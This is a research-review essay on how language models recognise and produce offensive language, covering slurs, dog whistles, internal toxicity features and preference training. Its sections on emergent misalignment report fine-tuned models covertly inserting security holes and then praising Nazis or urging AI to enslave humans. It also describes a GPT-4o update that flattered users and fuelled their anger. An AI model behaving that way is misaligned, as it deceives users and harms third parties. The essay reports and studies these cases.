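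Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether models can distinguish using hateful language from mentioning it. They used hateful statements and replies that experts had written to counter them. The replies often repeated a few words of the original to reject them. GPT-4 mistook 20% of the replies for uses of hateful language, with a margin of error of about nine points, and mistook only 4% of the hateful statements for mentions. When asked only whether a text was hate speech, it flagged 8.9% of the replies.

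Gligorić and colleagues then changed the prompt to explain the distinction, give a few examples and tell GPT-4 to reason step by step. GPT-4 now flagged only 1.6% of the replies, and its detection of real hate speech fell only slightly, from 80% to 78%. A better prompt can't give a model a concept it lacks entirely, so GPT-4 could evidently draw most of the distinction but often didn't apply it without being told to.

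The errors that remained without the new prompt were associated with particular words. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12% of replies that defended Jewish people and none of those that defended disabled people. Toxicity classifiers make the same mistake with the names of groups.

In *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) built a stricter test in Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English common on Indian social media. It pairs sentences that share a slur and a target. In their main example, one sentence reports that someone called a woman the slur, and the other says that calling a woman that is wrong. A system gets credit for a pair only if it labels both sentences correctly. A frontier language model labelled all 416 sentences correctly, but it had helped to write them, so Yadav and Bhardwaj treat its perfect score as a ceiling. Some of the labels are also debatable. The first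 sentence in the example is labelled misogynistic, although it only reports what someone said.

Much simpler programs give more informative results. Yadav and Bhardwaj masked the slurs and trained a basic classifier on which words and strings of letters appear in a sentence. They tested it on sentence patterns it had not seen in training. On the pairs with slurs, it labelled 93% of sentences correctly and got both sentences right in 82% of pairs. It relied mostly on words like "wrong" and "stop", so even a very simple program can usually tell use from mention in clean, templated sentences.

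It is less clear how much the distinction matters in practice. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) found that real replies to hateful posts had high toxicity scores. Removing quoted passages and replacing common slurs with "person" hardly changed the scores, so the people objecting to hate speech in that collection seem to have been rude in their own words.

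### Friend or stranger

Now suppose Dana uses the same slur to greet her friends in a group for wheelchair users, as a joke they all share. Linguists call this reclaiming a slur. The same text could be an insult, depending on who says it to whom.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language-model systems on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs that Black people, LGBTQ people and women have partly reclaimed. Four were general models, including GPT-4o, and four were built for content moderation. Members of the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. Chance and Chang measured agreement with the majority of these judges using Cohen's kappa:

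κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two people would agree on half the posts by chance and they agree on 60%, κ is 0.1 / 0.5, or 0.2. Perfect agreement gives 1. The systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. They did worst on the N-word, where nearly every score was below zero. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system did better, and only after the prompt defined the two kinds of use. WildGuard, another moderation system, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

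The definitions helped some systems and hurt others, but they reliably changed how the models justified their answers. When the prompt described reclaimed use in terms of pride and camaraderie, the models used those words heavily in their explanations and mostly dropped the distinctive vocabulary they had used for each slur. The word "reclamatory", which came from the prompt, became one of the most characteristic words in explanations of why a post was derogatory. One would expect this from a system that is good at matching text to a prompt but represents little of what the people in the post are doing.

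Chance and Chang may be too pessimistic in one case. When they told Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was acceptable, its estimates that posts broke the rules fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. They describe this as a uniform shift that lowered the estimates without helping the model tell the two kinds of post apart, but the drop was about twice as large for reclaimed posts, which the instruction was meant to affect.

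These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The human judges hardly agreed with each other, which also limits how well any system could do. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected the judgements for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* from 21 people recruited through groups for AI researchers. The judges' agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.06 for the N-word and no more than 0.21 for any of the three. When a system is marked wrong on this test, it has often disagreed with three people out of five.

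The judges were asked to suppose that the author belonged to the group, but Chance and Chang's description of the models' task mentions no such assumption. Part of the gap may therefore come from the models lacking information that the judges had. Chance and colleagues found that, except for the slur against women, Perspective's scores were closer to what the judges would have reported if the author were an outsider.

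Some developers try to infer the missing fact about the author. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, built a system that first estimates whether the author belongs to the LGBTQ+ community, then uses that estimate to judge whether a slur is reclaimed. This is reasonable engineering, but it will misjudge people whose writing doesn't match the patterns the system associates with their community.

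Reclaimed slurs support the critics' view that the meaning of words depends on speakers and listeners, but they are weak evidence that grounding during training would solve the problem. Even a person who had seen many wheelchairs and offended many people couldn't tell whether Dana's greeting was friendly if her name were removed. He would need information about this conversation, which a model can get from its prompt. A fairer test would give models and people the same facts about the author and compare their answers.

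### Coded insults

A dog whistle is a phrase that sounds innocent to most people but carries a second, often hateful message for people who recognize it. For example, when some speakers attack "cosmopolitan" elites, most listeners hear a complaint about well-travelled people, while others hear an attack on Jews.

Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, collected 340 dog whistles and asked GPT-3 what they meant. Without further help, GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning 8.5% of the time. When the prompt defined dog whistles and asked what the phrase "secretly" meant, that rose to 54.3%. GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning of about 80% of the expressions in response to at least one prompt. It had therefore learned something about most of them, but usually gave the innocent meaning unless the prompt hinted at a hidden one.

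GPT-3 got 56% of its answers right on phrases from mainstream politics but 29% on internet slang, possibly because journalists and academics often explain the political phrases. Mendelsohn and colleagues write that a dog whistle's meaning can't be determined by form alone. That is clearly true of a single sentence, but a model can also learn from text that explains the meaning, such as an article saying that "cosmopolitan" can mean "Jewish".

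Classifiers are easier to fool. Perspective gave hateful sentences much lower toxicity scores when a dog whistle took the place of the group's name.

Language models still have trouble with newer coded terms. In some French online forums, "Swedes" is a sarcastic term for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. *ToxiFrench* (2025) describes how GPT-4o-mini took a post about the cost of "teachers and Swedes" literally. A French speaker who had never visited those forums would probably have done the same. A list of coded terms isn't enough to catch others, because they are everyday words most of the time. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) gives the example of "soy", which is usually a food and sometimes a jibe that a liberal man is weak and effeminate.

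Irony is another way to insult somebody politely. A forum user could answer Dana's complaint with "What a hard life you have," and nothing in the sentence is rude. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models could read short stories and choose what a character meant. In one story, a father whose children are fighting in the back of the car remarks how pleasant it is. The best models usually chose the intended meaning over the literal one for indirect requests and metaphors, but they did poorly on irony and humour. Those models are now four years old, so the result may not apply to current ones.

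### Finding toxicity inside a model

A model's answers to questions may not reflect what happens when it writes. Researchers have therefore looked for toxicity in models' internal states, with probes like those that others used for colours and places. Here they can also change a state and see whether the model writes differently. If v is a direction associated with toxic text and x is the vector at some layer, they replace x with

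x′ = x + αv

A positive α strengthens the direction, and a negative α weakens it.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on GPT-2's internal states to separate toxic from harmless comments, then searched the network for stored vectors that pointed in a similar direction to the probe. Several of these vectors made swear words and insults more probable, and subtracting them as the model generated text made the output less toxic. So GPT-2's internal states carry information about toxicity, which the model uses mostly to produce toxic words.

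Lee and colleagues then trained GPT-2 further on pairs of continuations, one toxic and one not, to make it favour the non-toxic ones. Its average toxicity score on difficult prompts fell from about 0.45 to 0.21. The toxic vectors were almost unchanged, but training had made many small adjustments elsewhere that kept the model from activating them. When they made seven of the vectors much easier to activate, the toxicity returned to its original level.

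In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did similar work on a much larger system, Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic assistant that has had post-training and accepts images. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into millions of features, each active only occasionally. One feature was active on text about hatred and slurs. When the team forced it to 20 times its normal maximum, Claude alternated between writing racist abuse and denouncing that abuse as hate speech and itself as a deplorable bot.

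This example doesn't show remorse, since web pages that contain racist abuse often also contain people condemning it, and a feature that tracks the topic could bring up both. But the same intervention produced both the abuse and the condemnation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models produce slurs because nothing in them represents that slurs are offensive.

Toxicity may even be easier to control in a model trained on plenty of it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a text-only model with a billion parameters. Every version got the same clean web text, and some also got varying amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, up to a quarter of the training data. More 4chan data made the models' ordinary output more toxic, but it also made toxicity easier to read from their internal states.

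The team then weakened the toxicity direction in each model as it generated text. Models trained on about 10% 4chan data then produced less toxic text than models trained only on clean data, and lost less of their general ability. Li and colleagues think this happens because a network with few examples of a concept stores it in directions that overlap with other concepts, so changing those directions also disturbs unrelated things. With more examples, they think, the concept gets a direction that overlaps less with others.

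If this holds for larger models, the strict filtering that Welbl and colleagues tried has a drawback, because it also removes the examples a model would learn the concept from. However, 4chan posts have a very recognisable style, and the cleaner direction might partly represent that style. The finding also applies only to models that somebody later corrects, since the clean data was better without the correction.

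### From insecure code to hateful answers

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) got hateful output from GPT-4o after training it further on data that contained no hateful language. In each of the 6,000 training examples, a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning the flaw. The hateful output appeared when they asked the model questions unrelated to programming.

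Betley and colleagues selected eight questions, to which the model gave disturbing answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The model wrote that AI should enslave humanity. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes named leading Nazis and praised them, and it answered a question about women and men with crude sexism. The researchers call this emergent misalignment because broad bad behaviour emerged from narrow training. They found a weaker version in Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model that works only with text, so the effect doesn't depend on images.

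In a control experiment, the team trained another copy of the model on the same insecure code, but this time the user explicitly asked for it for a computer security class. That copy gave almost no disturbing answers. The two training sets contained the same code but implied different things about the assistant. In the first set, the assistant was quietly harming someone who trusted it.

Neither of the main explanations in this debate explains this result very well. The further training taught GPT-4o no new slurs and removed nothing it had learned about the world or its users, so its grounding, whatever that amounts to, stayed the same. The original training data must have supplied the Nazis and the sexism in its answers, as the data explanation says. But the model had already learned from that data when it answered the same questions harmlessly, so something had changed which parts of the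 data it drew on.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers looked for what changes inside a model when training on bad code makes it misbehave more broadly. They first showed that training on subtly wrong advice about health or car maintenance had similar effects. They then used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's internal activity before and after such training, and picked out the features that had become more active. To interpret each feature, they looked at which ordinary documents activated it most.

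The feature with the strongest influence, named the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally repugnant characters, such as war criminals and villains. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned versions suppressed such answers. Several other influential features related to sarcasm and satire. Training a misaligned model on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to return it to normal.

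The feature's name is the researchers' interpretation, and a feature that responds to villains' speech may also respond to things they didn't notice. The interventions are stronger evidence than the name because they show that the feature influences what the model writes.

These results fit Andreas's account, in which models represent whoever wrote their text. An assistant that slips security holes into people's code is probably malicious, and malicious characters in books and on forums also tend to say hateful things. The additional training apparently made GPT-4o write as such a character would. On this account, the reply to Dana that opened with "Boo hoo" is a small case of the same thing. Grok's posts in July 2025 may be another case, although Grok had been prompted to match tone.

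On this explanation, the model needs a good representation of what offends. To write a convincing character who hates disabled people, it has to distinguish the slur from the neutral name, because he would choose the word that hurts them. So some offensive output comes from a character the model represents well, and a better grasp of the word's meaning wouldn't remove it. How much offensive output arises this way is unknown, because the experiments changed models on purpose and nobody has measured how often such features are active when an ordinary base model produces a slur.

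### Is recognising offence just a skill with form?

Bender and Koller would answer most of this section with their octopus thought experiment. The octopus could learn from form alone that certain words on the cable bring angry replies, and could sort messages by whether they would bring one. Sorting insults correctly would not show that it knew what an insult was or that anyone had felt hurt.

Much of the evidence fits this reply. In Yadav and Bhardwaj's test, a simple word-counting program could tell most uses of a slur from mentions. GPT-4's mistakes in the 2024 study correlated with the names of groups. The models that judged reclaimed slurs adopted their prompt's vocabulary on both sides of the question. Even the internal directions may represent a style of writing, since people who want to offend write in recognisable ways.

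The reply is weaker against the experiments with personas. The insecure code contained no insults or angry replies, and the same code had a different effect when the user had asked for insecure code. For training on this code to lead a model to praise Nazis, the model has to connect harmful code with hateful opinions through something more abstract than shared words, such as the kind of person who would produce both. A critic can still call that connection a pattern in form, because the model learned it from text, but "form" then includes everything about people's motives that can be learned from text, and it is no longer obvious what a learner with only form would lack.

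If the critics are right that recognition is only skill with form, their reply would defend the claim that models don't understand insults, but weaken the claim that this lack of understanding explains why models write them. Skill with form would be enough for the first part of Tom's check, telling that the slur is offensive in a reply to Dana. GPT-2 had a crude version of that skill in 2021, but it wrote offensive text at its usual rate until researchers used the skill to guide its choice of words.

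The critics still have a narrower point about the cases where models did badly. The effect of a reclaimed slur, a new code word or an ironic remark depends on what particular people know about each other. Even a large amount of text about a group is a poor guide to how one member will take a remark from a particular stranger. A model could represent perfectly that the slur offends most wheelchair users without representing that Dana minds it less than being called brave.

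## What listeners' responses change

A text-only base model gets no reactions to what it writes. If this lack of reactions is why nothing stopped the bot on Dana's forum from posting a slur, a model should become less offensive once an audience's reactions change how it behaves. Developers have tried several kinds of audience since 2016, with very different results.

### Tay's listeners

Microsoft meant its chatbot Tay to learn from the people who talked to it. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes Tay as intended to be a good-natured young American woman, and BBC's *Tay* reports that it was aimed at social media users aged 18 to 24. Tay would also repeat whatever a user told it to. According to Neowin, some users dictated hateful sentences, and people then shared Tay's posts without that context.

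A Microsoft spokesperson told eWeek that some users had coordinated to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". Peter Lee of Microsoft Research apologised on 25 March and wrote that the tweets did not represent "how we designed Tay".

Tay's dictated posts only repeated users' words, so they are no evidence of what an audience can teach. The posts that Tay composed are more relevant. eWeek reports that it began by parroting users and ended up generating racially charged posts of its own, but it is unclear how many of these came from what users had taught it that day. Many of Tay's answers to questions about taboo subjects were also offensive, though nobody had dictated them.

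Tay is evidence against the idea that interaction with any audience would stop a model from repeating offensive text. Live Science attributed Tay's failure partly to a lack of social interaction, but Tay had plenty of interaction during its one day online, much of it with people who wanted it to be racist. Its audience was more like the friends who teach a child a swear word than the family whose objections at dinner make the child stop using it.

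### Helpers and trolls

Six years later, Meta tried again with a public chatbot that it wanted to keep improving with data from its users (*BlenderBot 3*, 2022). Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) report in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* that paid reviewers judged 31% of the users' messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. About 13% of all messages were therefore judged rude or inappropriate, and a chatbot that simply copied its users would produce such messages at about the same rate.

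To find out how much damage such users could do, Ju and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise unsafe messages from only 200 examples, which they divided among simulated users. The classifier's error rate was 4% when every user labelled messages honestly and 31% when half the users were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels.

The team tried to find the trolls by training a model on part of the data and using it to predict the labels in the rest. A label that disagrees with the prediction is suspicious, and a user with many such labels is more suspicious still. One method gives each label a trust score:

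score = α × f + (1 − α) × g

Here f is the probability that the model gives to the user's label, g is the average of f over the same user's other labels, and α sets how much weight each gets. Suppose two users mark the same sneer as safe and the model gives that label a probability of 0.6. If g is 0.2 for the first user and 0.9 for the second, then with α at 0.5 the scores are 0.4 and 0.75. A system with a cutoff of 0.5 would discard the first user's label and keep the second's.

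The most successful method against ordinary trolls dropped the worst users and then removed suspicious labels from the rest. It cut the classifier's error rate from 31% to 12%, close to the 8% reached when the team knew exactly which users were trolls and removed their data. On messages to BlenderBot 3, considering a user's history also worked better than judging each message separately.

But no method helped against users who wrote only subtle abuse and always marked it as safe. Without any filtering, these users raised the error rate to 21%, and dropping suspicious users raised it to 38%. Ju and colleagues think this happened partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such abuse. Reddit threads have a similar gap if the people bothered by subtle abuse don't reply to it.

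These filters can also remove honest users. When all the users were honest, some methods discarded correct labels and made the classifier slightly worse. Dana might be the only user who marks an obscure insult for wheelchair users as unsafe. A model trained on everyone else's labels will label it safe, and if her labels differ from the model's often enough, her record will look like a troll's.

*Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) proposes having several users rate each message and inferring the correct labels from the pattern of their answers. In experiments, this worked even when most users were trolls, as long as the trolls were consistent. Once the pattern is known, a user who reverses every label provides as much information as one who reverses none. The method helps less when users sincerely disagree about what is offensive, because then there may be no single correct label.

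### How training on ratings works

Companies can avoid most trolls by paying people to judge a model's answers. Suppose the prompt is Dana's complaint about the bus. The model writes two replies, one with advice on reporting the broken ramp and one with the slur, and a rater picks the advice. The developer collects many thousands of such choices and trains a second network, the reward model, to give each reply a score r that predicts them. A common formula for the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

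P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the advice scores 2 and the slur −3, the formula predicts that raters will choose the advice 99.3% of the time. As in next-token training, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, which here is the rater's choice.

The developer then trains the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Pushed too far, this can produce strange text that happens to score well, so a common method also charges the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. It maximises the average of

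r(y) − β × ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

where y is a reply, π₀(y) is its probability before this stage, π(y) is its probability now, and β sets the size of the charge.

The best solution has a simple form. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one reply to another can't improve the average, so the expression above must have the same value for every reply. Rearranging it gives a probability proportional to

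π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

This is the same formula as for Dana's neighbour Tom, except that a low reward replaces the expected hurt h and 1/β replaces his concern λ. If replies containing the slur have a probability of 0.02 before training and score five points below the alternatives, then with β = 1 the trained model uses the slur in about one of every 7,000 replies, the same rate as Tom.

Training only approximates this solution in practice, but the formula shows how ratings could supply the check that a base model lacks, including the part that makes the model act on its estimate. Unlike Tom's h, which was the hurt he expected Dana to feel, r predicts what a rater would choose.

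### From InstructGPT to current assistants

In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI introduced InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to write and compare answers, used this work to train GPT-3 further, and tested both models on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. When both models were instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic texts than GPT-3. Without the instruction, this advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was more toxic than GPT-3's.

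The result makes sense because OpenAI had told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when they judged answers for training, even where a request might lead to harm. The model therefore became better at following instructions, whether or not they asked for polite text.

Current assistants do much better, although their makers measure something different. OpenAI's August system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report published with the model, gives the share of answers that didn't break OpenAI's policies in difficult conversations taken from real use, many of which earlier models had failed. For hate, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.982 and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna 0.965, without the extra filters that OpenAI adds in its products. On requests that combined text and images, they scored 0.986 and 0.984 for hate.

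The text scores probably rest on few conversations. The card doesn't include the number, but the smallest set that could produce both figures is 57, with one failure for Sol and two for Luna. GPT-5.5 Instant, an older model, scored 1.000 until a June update lowered its score to 0.965, which would be two failures out of 57. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between that updated model and either new one.

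In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that its next model did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on the difficult conversations in every category. But newer models don't always improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model gave slightly fewer harmless answers to single requests than its predecessor, mainly because of requests about illegal substances.

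The figures for hate can't be compared with Gopher's 0.4%. Gopher wrote without a prompt and a classifier scored the result for toxicity, whereas OpenAI chose conversations in which its models tended to fail. The figures also don't isolate the effect of human ratings, because OpenAI filters its training data and rewards models for several things at once, including following its written policies. The cards are therefore good evidence that post-trained assistants seldom produce hate speech even in hard cases, but weak evidence about which part of the training is responsible.

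### Is a rater a listener?

A rating resembles the signs of success or failure that Bender and Koller expected a model to learn something from. But the rater is reading a reply to somebody else. She compares two answers to Dana's post under a company's instructions, clicks on one and moves on to the next pair. If she rejects the reply with the slur because it is cruel and another because it is badly spelled, the two rejections look the same in the data. Cojocariu's objection that training passes on only a number applies fully here.

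The reward score also depends on who the raters are. Suppose 95 of 100 raters prefer a reply with a joke about wheelchairs, and the five who prefer a plainer reply are the only wheelchair users. The reward model fits these choices best when the joke scores ln(0.95 / 0.05), or about 2.9 points, higher than the plainer reply. Training would then make the joke more likely, even though every rater who uses a wheelchair preferred the other reply.

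People in a conversation rely on common ground, the information they presume they share, and each remark they accept adds to it. For example, "We should go there" makes no sense until somebody has mentioned a place. *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context* (Sterken and Kirkpatrick, 2025) argues that training a model to be honest, helpful and harmless doesn't make it good at building and tracking common ground, and that the usual training methods give it a fixed way of communicating.

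Dana and her friends have built up common ground over years of joking, which makes the slur a friendly greeting among them. A reward model that has learned only that raters dislike the word will give it a low score even in their conversations. Sterken and Kirkpatrick also discuss context collapse, in which audiences with different norms merge into one and a speaker can no longer suit their words to each. Collecting ratings from many people for a single model risks the same problem. Similarly, in 2025, when 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default personality "can't capture every preference".

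A paid rating is therefore a poor substitute for a listener if the aim is to make a model a participant in conversation in Birhane and McGann's sense, but a better one if the aim is only to give the model a check on common slurs. Most raters know those words and can predict fairly well how people will take them, as Tom could without first insulting Dana.

### Approval without harmlessness

People who press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer are much closer to listeners in the critics' sense, because the answer was for them. In April 2025 OpenAI used their reactions as an additional reward signal in an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing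 the update three days after it finished releasing it.

According to OpenAI, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users sometimes prefer a model that agrees with them.

An example with invented numbers shows how a change in weights can do this. Suppose a man complains to the chatbot that wheelchair users hold up his bus, and adds an insult. The main signal scores a reply that agrees with him at −2 and one that politely disagrees at +1. The thumbs signal scores them at +2 and −1. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has the rest, agreement scores −1.2 in total and disagreement scores 0.6, so training favours disagreement. If the main signal's weight falls to 40%, agreement scores 0.4 and disagreement scores −0.2, so training favours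 agreement.

Dana cannot press a button in this conversation because she never sees it. The person who responds made the insult, and the people it harms are not part of the conversation. Even a perfect record of how addressees react would leave out this kind of harm.

OpenAI's tests before the release had a similar weakness. The company tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Relying on users' approval was part of what had gone wrong in training, so a test of approval was unlikely to reveal the fault. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision.

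This is a company's early account of its own mistake, and it doesn't measure how much the thumbs data contributed, because several changes happened at once. It also concerns flattery, not slurs. But a model that encourages a user's anger at other people is similar to the chatbots that agreed with offensive comments on Reddit, and here the approval came directly from the listener.

### Checking whether the listener understood

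Training on ratings also affects communicative grounding, the work people do to make sure they understand each other. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took records of people giving emotional support, teaching English or asking for donations to charity. They cut off each record just before the supporter, teacher or fundraiser spoke and had a model write that turn. The model had the same preceding conversation as the person, so they could compare the model's turn directly with the person's.

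The study counted three kinds of turn: questions that clear up a possible misunderstanding, follow-up questions that ask for more, and acknowledgements such as "I see". GPT-3.5 produced these 77.5% less often than people did. In the emotional support conversations, human supporters asked a follow-up question in 28% of their turns, compared with 11% for GPT-3.5. The supporters asked for clarification in 3% of turns, and GPT-3.5 never did. In a teaching example, a student says she is the leader of her class. The teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?", while GPT-3.5 congratulates her on the responsibility.

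To look for the cause, the team trained the small open model Mistral 7B in stages. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers had no clear effect on how well the model's use of these turns matched people's. Further training on preferences between answers made the match steadily worse. Those preferences came from a language model, but the team found a similar decline of about 40% in models that other researchers had trained on human ratings.

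The ratings data may explain this, since questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred answers in the Mistral training data and 18.4% of the rejected ones. A rater who sees only one exchange will tend to prefer an answer that completes the task immediately, even if a question would have led to a better answer two turns later.

Producing more acknowledgements and follow-up questions doesn't by itself make a model time them well. After preference training, Mistral acknowledged the other person more often, but the timing of its acknowledgements matched the human supporters' less well than before. When the team told GPT-3.5 to ask more questions, its follow-ups rose to 42% of turns, well above the human rate, but their timing was still poor.

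Shaikh and colleagues, who counted clarifications in chat logs in their 2025 study, also tested later models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model o3-mini. They collected 1,740 opening requests from real chats and used a trained predictor to sort them by what the user would probably do next. If the user was likely to have to correct or clarify something, the model should ask a question first. The models averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from choosing at random among asking for clarification, following up and simply answering. They correctly handled 96% of the requests that needed no question, but only about 2% of the others.

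The models failed mostly because of their default behavior. When the predictor flagged likely trouble, the team added an instruction to ask a question, and a small Llama model then scored 54%, higher than any of the larger models without such help. GPT-4 had improved similarly when its prompt explained the difference between using a slur and mentioning it.

Assistants now ask clarifying questions more often, but these questions can lead people to accept faulty advice. In the 2026 experiment *Is That Clear?*, 180 people used an assistant to make everyday decisions, such as which apartment to rent. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Some of its recommendations broke a requirement explicitly stated in the task. People who had answered questions accepted more of these faulty recommendations unchanged, and they were more likely to miss a fault in a part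 of the decision that a question had covered. They also felt better understood, so the belief that Clark and Brennan's criterion depends on can evidently be wrong.

For offensive text, the more important finding is that preference training reduced InstructGPT's toxic output when the prompt asked for respect, while in other models it weakened the habit of checking whether people had been understood. The two results come from different systems and different ratings, so they don't prove a trade-off. But they count against the idea that a model becomes less offensive because it gets better at communicative grounding, since raters can teach a model to avoid a slur without teaching it to ask clarifying questions.

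### Small models with a teacher

Because children seem to learn words better from people who respond to them than from broadcasts, some researchers have tested whether interaction also helps small language models. In *Once Upon a Time* (2025), a teacher model rated a small model's stories for readability, coherence and creativity. One million words of this training improved the small model's storytelling as much as 410 million words of next-word prediction.

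*Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) had more mixed results. The researchers trained a small model only on dialogue and then rewarded it for more communicative replies. It became good at recognising which reply fits a conversation but did worse than other small models on most standard language tests. One preference-training method further improved its handling of dialogue, while another had mixed or harmful effects.

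Both experiments concern language skills, so they offer no direct evidence on insults. The storytelling result suggests that responses can be a very efficient way to teach a model whatever the responder scores. The responder was a program without feelings, and the model still learned from its ratings, so a responder probably doesn't need a stake in the conversation for a model to learn from its responses.

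That efficiency does not by itself prevent offensive replies. Suppose a company trained the bot on Dana's forum in the way described above, but took its ratings from the people who set out to corrupt Tay. If they scored replies with the slur five points above the alternatives, the same formula would raise the probability of such a reply from one in 50 to about three in four.
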